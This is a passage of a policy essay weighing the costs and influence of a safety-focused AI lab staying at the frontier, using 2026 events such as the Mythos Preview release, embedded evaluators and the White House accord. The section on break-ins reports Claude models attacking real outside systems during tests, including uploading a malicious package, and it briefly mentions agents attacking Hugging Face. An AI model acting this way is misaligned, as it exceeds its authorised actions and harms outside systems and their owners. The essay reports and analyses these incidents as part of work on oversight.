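Researchers inside a lab can also get more done. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on this and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, it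 suggests that someone who moves to a frontier lab may gain a great deal of research labour.

Knowing how a lab divides its resources between safety and capabilities would help in judging whether the exchange is worthwhile. Anthropic published figures on its computing use for one week in July, but warned that safety research generally needs less computing power, so safety's share of computing does not reflect the whole effort. METR planned to check the division independently, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

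### Compromises

Compromises are the hardest holding cost to measure, because a company rarely says what it would have done without competitors. Outsiders can see at least one of them, which is secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be right, and it reduces the first of the holding costs, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence. A lab that is further ahead also has more information of this kind to withhold.

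The public version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models was more definite about how much AI was speeding up the company's research than the company's own analysis supported. It said that AI was speeding up the research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a best estimate of just under two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public and private versions may differ for reasons other than competition.

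The largest compromise concerns speed. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to control it. Yet by Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that can do exactly that, build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with roughly the access of employees) without waiting for other labs, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

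This pressure returns with every major decision, and it depends more on the gap to the next company than on rank. A lab a year ahead could wait a few months without losing its lead, while one level with two competitors would feel pressure over a delay of even a week.

### Whether one more competitor matters

Supporters often reply that the field was already racing and that one more competitor changes little. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, has defended his early investment in Anthropic this way. He argues that prominent AI founders raise money easily, and that without him venture capitalists would most likely have funded the company from the start, as they did other firms founded by people from OpenAI. He allows that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, but he does not think the world would obviously be better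 if he had declined. He also spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety, and thinks the money is most needed if AI advances quickly.

Tallinn's argument about his own money may well be right. But he compares Anthropic with his investment to Anthropic without it, which does not show how fast the field would have moved if the company had not existed. Only a few developers are at the frontier, and removing one of three serious competitors would reduce competitive pressure more than removing one of twenty.

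Tallinn accepts one objection as fair. Some decision theorists hold that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Ten investors or engineers might each be right that they make little difference alone, yet make a large one together. The cryptographer Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic mainly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and to avoid a financial interest that might bias him in its favour. The decision-theory argument was not his reason, as he doubts that people's choices are linked closely enough for it to apply.

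The reply also creates a problem for anyone who believes in the race to the top. If rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, they have the same reasons to match its models and its speed. A defender who thinks rivals copy the safety practices much more than the speed has to explain why competition would have that effect. Amodei's hiring stories are some evidence that competition spreads caution, but they don't show that it spreads caution more than haste.

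### Costs already paid

Some critics think that Amodei's work on larger models at OpenAI, followed by the founding of Anthropic, brought powerful AI substantially closer. Even if they are right, leaving the frontier now would not recover the lost time, so that loss is a sunk cost and should not affect today's decision. The decision should depend on how the further harm from staying compares with the influence it would preserve. For the same reason, supporters can't justify staying by pointing to the revenue Anthropic has given up or the years it has spent building its position.

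The money Anthropic has committed but not yet paid is also partly a sunk cost. If Anthropic owes the $800 billion whether or not it keeps training frontier models, the payment is not a cost of staying at the frontier. But the company could hardly pay without selling such models. The contracts therefore make leaving the frontier more expensive for shareholders, without reducing the risk to the public if Anthropic stays.

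The release of Claude 3 Opus cannot be undone, but it is still a reason to doubt that a lab will hold back when it has the chance to lead. People deciding whether to found or fund another safety-focused lab should count all of these costs, because they have not yet incurred any of them.

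## Safety demonstrations that others believe and copy

The influence that is supposed to justify these downsides starts with safety demonstrations, which already have a track record. People have two reasons to believe a lab's demonstration on a frontier model. The model is current, so they can't dismiss the result as a fault of an obsolete system, and the lab may be admitting something that could hurt its business. For the demonstration to have influence, rivals, customers or regulators must then change what they do.

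For a demonstration of safe practice to work, rivals must be willing to take on the burden of the practice as well as believe the demonstration, whereas a demonstration of danger mostly has to be believed. Rivals may also copy the name of a safe practice and leave out the burdensome part.

### When a demonstration is credible

A lab that calls its own model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful, so listeners have reason to be suspicious. The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. In Spence's model, a degree is informative only because less able people find it harder to get one. More generally, an action is a credible signal when people who are faking must give up more to take it than people who aren't.

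Suppose that withholding a model costs a lab R in lost sales. If the model really is dangerous, withholding it also saves the lab D, which covers lawsuits, blame and whatever weight the lab gives to harming other people. Whether or not the model is dangerous, the lab gains B from being believed, in publicity and in the trust of officials. A lab with a dangerous model will withhold it if B + D is greater than R. A bluffing lab will do so if B alone is greater than R. Withholding therefore separates the two only when

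B < R < B + D

With R at 10, D at 8 and B (the value of publicity) at 5, the honest lab withholds its model and the bluffer does not. If B were 12, both would withhold, and onlookers could not tell which lab was honest.

Letting outsiders inspect the lab can be a better signal, because inspection does little harm to a lab that behaves as it claims and much more to one with something to hide. But that difference shrinks if the lab can remove whatever it dislikes from the inspectors' report. Promising to let inspectors in harms neither kind of lab until it has to keep the promise.

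Signals matter less when the audience can check the claim directly, as it partly could in the best-known demonstration of 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie review the evidence in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The model had found thousands of flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in the OpenBSD operating system. It made 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Anthropic's previous flagship model. Anthropic decided Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public.

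Instead, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could repair the software first. *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

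Anthropic therefore gave up real money. But the publicity was also valuable to a company that would file for a stock market listing in October, so B may not have been far below R. One reader of Schneier's blog called the danger claim marketing hype and compared it to OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019. It is also somewhat unclear who decided on the delay. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". If officials wanted the delay, it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do unprompted.

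Schneier and Lie saw Anthropic's decision to withhold the model as evidence that the company was serious, but complained that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic gave part of the answer on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real, but they agreed with the high or critical rating in only 62 per cent of cases.

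Other organisations could test the model for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview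 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, though its advantage in finding flaws might lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

### The policy response to Mythos

Officials reacted before most of this evidence existed. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders three days later. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, reports that Anthropic had already briefed senior US officials privately and that the Washington meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. By 17 April, the Treasury and other agencies wanted access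 to the model themselves, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A more formal response came on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under the order, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. The final order also forbids agencies to require licences or prior clearance. The same day, Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

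Defense One links the administration's change of approach to Mythos, but adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber heightened the concern. The main idea was also not new. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that a government centre already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, under a process that began in the Biden administration. PPC Land notes that the new framework also resembles a mandatory Biden-era review that Trump revoked in January 2025. Mythos seems to have given the administration a reason to set up a milder review after scrapping the earlier one.

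Without Anthropic, another company would probably have made a similar demonstration later in the year. This is a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's index, which put GPT-5.5 about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. An extra four months can help people repairing software a great deal, if they can use the time. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to report them more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, but conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system.

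The restricted release may have mattered more than the head start, since a rival might have sold an equally capable model to everyone. Within ten days, OpenAI announced that it would also withhold a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example had some effect, although OpenAI had held back GPT-2 two years before Anthropic existed. Such imitation can also make a restricted release a weaker signal. If customers come to see it as a sign of a powerful model, labs will have a commercial reason to restrict models that aren't especially dangerous.

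### Scaling policies after 2023

The main earlier example of a safety practice spreading between labs is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company names dangerous abilities its future models might acquire and the safeguards it will need before it goes further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with advice from METR, then called ARC Evals. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That month sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies, and by the end of 2025 about a dozen had done so.

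The policies had many components in common, which METR sets out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025. Typically a company would test its models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and tie stronger safeguards to higher levels of ability.

The policies differed more in what a company had to do when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI ruled out further development only for models that it still rated "critical" after adding safeguards, and in 2025 it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory and gave itself until early 2025 to put it into practice. The rivals had copied the structure more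 closely than the obligation to stop, which could hurt them most and which Anthropic itself later changed.

Anthropic's example was not the only reason other companies published safety policies. The British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI had announced its own preparedness work by then. Anthropic's example probably led companies to write the policies sooner and shaped them, but the companies would likely have made some written commitment anyway.

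### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic would go ahead whatever its rivals did, but Amodei called on governments to require the same of those rivals.

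Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea. Costly signalling helps explain why he replied so quickly. Once one leading lab has offered to let outsiders in, a rival that refuses looks as if it has something to hide. The rival can also agree without giving anything up until it has to decide how much outsiders may see.

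Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR's team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

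OpenAI took until 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, to name METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

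| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Limited by agreed rules; free discussion only with approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; not "employee-like", according to Transluce |
| Publication | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can require some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

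Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

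Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a broader agreement among AI companies, and did not mention Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

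OpenAI's programme copies part of the practice in substance. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. However, OpenAI's version gives outsiders less contact with the people who know where the problems are.

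More outside scrutiny was likely even without Anthropic's September commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By September OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about AI. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to slow the frontier. But OpenAI promised the same kind of access as Anthropic within hours of Anthropic's commitment, which suggests that Anthropic's example determined the form of the promise and probably its date.

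### Whether the original is worth copying

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic.

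He wrote this before METR published its reviews in November, which are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. It disagreed in public with Anthropic on whether the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. It also suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by describing the acceleration of its research as roughly two than as less than two, as Brinsa reports. A lab that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would have had reason to avoid an assessor who says such things. (METR had started this work in August, so the September commitment can't take all the credit.)

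The redactions weaken this evidence. METR was free to reveal how much Anthropic had removed, but readers still have to take its reasoning on trust, which makes Gyges's worries about independence more important. He is also right that the access is voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A finding that delayed a model would be much stronger evidence than a published disagreement.

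### Recruits as messengers

Amodei believes that practices also spread through recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. But he calls the practice only "X" and does not name the rivals, so outsiders can't check whether any of them changed their practices.

Losing a good researcher hurts a rival lab, so the lab has reason to take the loss seriously. The researcher's stated reason for moving is weaker evidence, because it is easy to give and a new employer asked for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite a safety practice even if it didn't decide the matter, which would mislead rivals about its importance. He thinks the effects are usually good. A rival that acts on an exaggerated report may still become safer, but it may also choose the version of the practice that is easiest to mention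 at an interview.

### Break-ins during testing

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

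The incidents make Anthropic less convincing as an example of safe practice. A company that restricts a model because it is so good at breaking into computers should be able to keep its test systems off the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, so the problem is common in the industry and does not show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals.

However, the incidents are more persuasive than most demonstrations of danger, because nobody chose them to advertise a product and admitting them was embarrassing. Amodei considered them less severe than the Hugging Face attack. He used that attack and the incidents at other companies to argue that every frontier developer should act as if it had suffered the same failure.

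### A standard that may be too low

When other labs copy a safety practice, risk falls only as much as the practice itself reduces it. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's "top" in the race to the top "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade if the safety practices would not be enough even if everyone adopted them, particularly since Amodei accepts that a lab can encourage better practices without being in first place.

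Defenders can answer that the standard can rise. Anthropic had no embedded evaluators when it published its first scaling policy, and it has since proposed laws that would go further than either. An inadequate precaution can also prevent some disasters or give people more time to prepare for others. But companies have so far been quickest to copy practices that cost them little. If the danger requires expensive practices, such as leaving a finished model unused for months, the spread of cheap ones is weak evidence that rivals would adopt them. That spread may even do harm if legislators assume that a widely shared standard is sufficient. Embedded evaluators could help prevent this mistake if companies let them publish findings that the standard is too low.

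## Influence on government decisions

Developers can ignore a safety practice, or drop it as easily as they adopted it, unless the law requires it. A safety-focused lab that can influence what governments require can therefore affect developers that would never follow its example.

### Why officials listen to frontier labs

Officials need technical knowledge that only developers have. The leading labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and regulators can't examine a model that a company has shown to no one. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, an essay from late 2025, argues that a frontier lab is one of the few organisations that can credibly declare a "warning shot", meaning a small harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Someone has to recognise the near miss and, after a cyberattack, trace it to AI, which is difficult without the developer's records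 of how customers use the model. Leicht considers continued frontier performance essential to Anthropic's relevance because a lab that falls behind is no longer included in the discussion.

Agencies may also come to depend on the product. Once staff have built a model into their work, replacing it takes time, which gives the supplier bargaining power. This power is greatest when no other company sells anything comparable. The Pentagon was careful to avoid relying on a single supplier. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

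A government that wants to test frontier models has to talk to the companies that build them, often before it talks to anyone else. Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not release it to the public. A company's rank has sometimes decided whether it is invited. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that officials left Meta's chief executive out of an AI meeting because they wanted only firms "currently leading in the space".

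The entry requirement now seems looser. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre secured early access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft was not among the top seven developers in Artificial Analysis's September ranking.

### Access, being heard and changing a decision

A lab has access when officials meet it or ask for its evidence, and it is heard when they take its evidence or arguments into account. Its influence can reduce risk only when it changes a decision, meaning that the government does something it would not have done without the lab. If a lab is certain to get a meeting, has a 50% chance of being heard, and then has a 10% chance of changing the decision, it will change one decision in twenty on average. More meetings will not raise that rate unless they also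 make officials more willing to listen.

Officials also hear from other frontier companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a few days in July when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted a letter in favour of open models, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and Zuckerberg argued for making powerful AI widely available. When well-informed companies give contradictory advice, an administration can choose the advice it already prefers.

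A dispute in May over the draft of the June executive order shows how far apart access and a changed decision can be. Besides early access to models, the draft provided for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats to banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. The Decoder also links the effort to Mythos. OpenAI supported the order. But people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to put it on hold. (Musk denied responsibility.)

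Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, first signalled that he could accept the draft, but then began to worry that a voluntary system might become mandatory in practice and that later administrations might abuse it. He telephoned Trump one Thursday morning without telling even his staff. On 2 June, Trump signed the milder version, which had a shorter period of access.

Sacks had influence because he could phone the president, and although he did not run an AI lab, his influence counted for more than a leading developer's support. The government still adopted a testing arrangement. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and wrote that many policymakers had become more open to acting. Mythos had helped to prompt the order, but people who disagreed with Anthropic had more influence over its terms.

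### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic tried to use its position as a supplier to get assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to its security.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the cases concerned parallel supply chain risk designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear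 the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Having a frontier model let Anthropic ask for conditions, because the Pentagon would not have argued over a product it did not want. But the military had three other developers under contract and could do without Anthropic, so the company lacked the leverage to obtain those conditions.

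The conditions bear on catastrophic risk. Amodei warned in his June essay that a fully automated drone army might help a government entrench its power by obeying unlawful orders that human soldiers would resist. Limits on such weapons would make that less likely, but they would do much less to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, the part of catastrophic risk that Anthropic discusses most.

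In the appeals case, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This complicates the argument from influence, because a safety-focused lab offers governments its skill in controlling how a model behaves, and here that control became a reason to exclude the lab. The designation does not force Anthropic to give up its conditions, but Anthropic now loses more by keeping them, and other developers can see that. The California ruling, however, offers some protection because it limits how far officials can punish a company for what it says.

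### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei signed an AI safety agreement with the same administration at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also signed. The one-page agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties or timetable and mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely.

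The dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls should prevent models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

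Zuckerberg, whom the White House had left out in 2023, was the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role, and *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds details from Politico. Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president. He discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at the lunch but did not sign.

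Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang ran the leading lab. Anthropic's influence, if it had any, came earlier and less directly. Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, seventeen days before the signing, and he later wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. His proposal may well have made outside evaluation an obvious thing to include, but a run of safety failures at several companies had also done so. An auditor hired by a company can also have far less access than an embedded evaluator.

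The accord could reduce risk somewhat by getting companies such as Meta and SpaceX to accept any outside auditors. But it could also give rivals a lower standard to meet, as OpenAI's limited programme of outside assessments suggests.

Signing also had a political drawback, because officials who oppose legislation can now point out that Anthropic signed a document based on self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled. The government gained regular meetings and a set of dates it can publicly hold the companies to, but little power to compel them.

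### The cryptography disclosures

The December cryptography discoveries are the best case for the value of frontier status. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

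On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the discoveries do not affect. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the Americans, that the discovery was new and valid. Neither government saw an immediate and widespread threat, and officials repeated that assessment when they met the accord's signatories on 3 December.

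In this case, a warning from frontier labs led directly to official action, and nobody could have given that warning without first discovering the weaknesses. But the government would probably have received a warning even if Anthropic had not existed, because OpenAI made its own discovery. Anthropic contributed a second, independent finding, which would have made the first harder to dismiss.

The reduction in catastrophic risk is also hard to separate from the cause of the danger. Replacing weak cryptography protects banks, hospitals and government networks, and a failure across all of them could be very serious. But the models that found the weaknesses are products of the same race that will eventually give similar abilities to less careful developers. The early warning is fully valuable only if those developers would have gained those abilities almost as soon without Anthropic.

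The disclosures also gave the security agencies an interest in controlling the research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the NSA wanted any further work to go through a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If the companies accepted the NSA's terms, the agency would have a say in what they study and perhaps in what they publish. That might be sensible for codebreaking, but it would make a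 lab less able to warn the public about dangers the government preferred to keep secret.

### Leicht's conflict of roles

In his essay, Leicht suggests why Anthropic can be persuasive in one dispute and an outcast in another. He thinks the company has been trying to be a neutral authority on what AI can do, an advocate of particular policies and a political renegade that keeps its distance from the Trump administration, while remaining a frontier developer. He accepts that these roles are consistent in principle, since someone who believed in AI's promise and worried about its risks would probably behave much as Anthropic does. But he argues that each role weakens the others in practice.

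Leicht's evidence comes from three episodes in late 2025. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law requiring more transparency from frontier developers. Its co-founder Jack Clark described a strategy of making AI systems more transparent, then using what this revealed to ask for further policies. The company also published a detailed report on a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its coding tool. Leicht thinks each decision was reasonable on its merits, but together they allowed critics to present the espionage report as lobbying.

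A lab's warning can carry much less weight if officials suspect that the lab wants regulation. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. They believe that a neutral lab would raise the alarm nine times in ten if the danger were real, and one time in ten if it were not. A warning should then raise their estimate to 69 per cent. If they suspect that the lab wants regulation and would raise the alarm six times in ten even if there were no danger, the same warning should raise their estimate to only 27 per cent. The lab may be equally honest in both cases. Leicht adds that a lab whose warnings are discounted has an incentive to publish still more alarming findings to compensate, which makes listeners more suspicious.

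He thinks Anthropic should concentrate on being a neutral authority, because hardly anyone else can do that. He doubts that it has much future as a policy advocate. Its attempt at a compromise on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, failed, and he suspects that SB 53 would have passed without Anthropic. He expects AI legislation to increasingly pass as a victory for one side, so the endorsement of a company in the middle will be of little use.

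The events of 2026 support his view that being a renegade harms a lab. Anthropic lost government contracts over its politics after he wrote. There was also suspicion of its motives, as when one official dismissed the May executive order as something that "doomers" wanted.

But he may have overestimated how neutral a lab has to be. Officials took Mythos and the later cryptographic findings seriously, even though Anthropic was by then openly campaigning for regulation. In both cases, other people could check the claim. A bank's engineers can confirm a software flaw without trusting the company that found it. Neutrality will matter more for warnings that are harder to verify, such as evidence that a model is concealing its intentions, and Anthropic expects those warnings to be the most important.

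Leicht also concedes that a pivot would bring little benefit in the next few years, because reputations change slowly. That is a serious problem for Anthropic, which expects the critical period soon. If it is right, it may have to advocate for policies now and accept that some people will trust its evidence less.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called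 this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The draft is also weaker than what Amodei publicly proposed in June. He compared AI to aircraft and called for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. A government agency, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government, would do the testing. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. "Unacceptable" is a much lower bar than "imminent" and "catastrophic". Evidence about the worst dangers is likely to be incomplete until late, so a government that must prove imminence to a judge might be able to act only when it is nearly too late.

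Anthropic may have had defensible reasons for the change. Amodei's June proposal already called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a court is one way to provide it. After the Pentagon dispute, the company had good reason to fear an administration that could block its models at will. The draft may also have been an attempt to win over a reluctant Congress. Either explanation would mean that the lab's experience with government had led it to propose weaker government powers.

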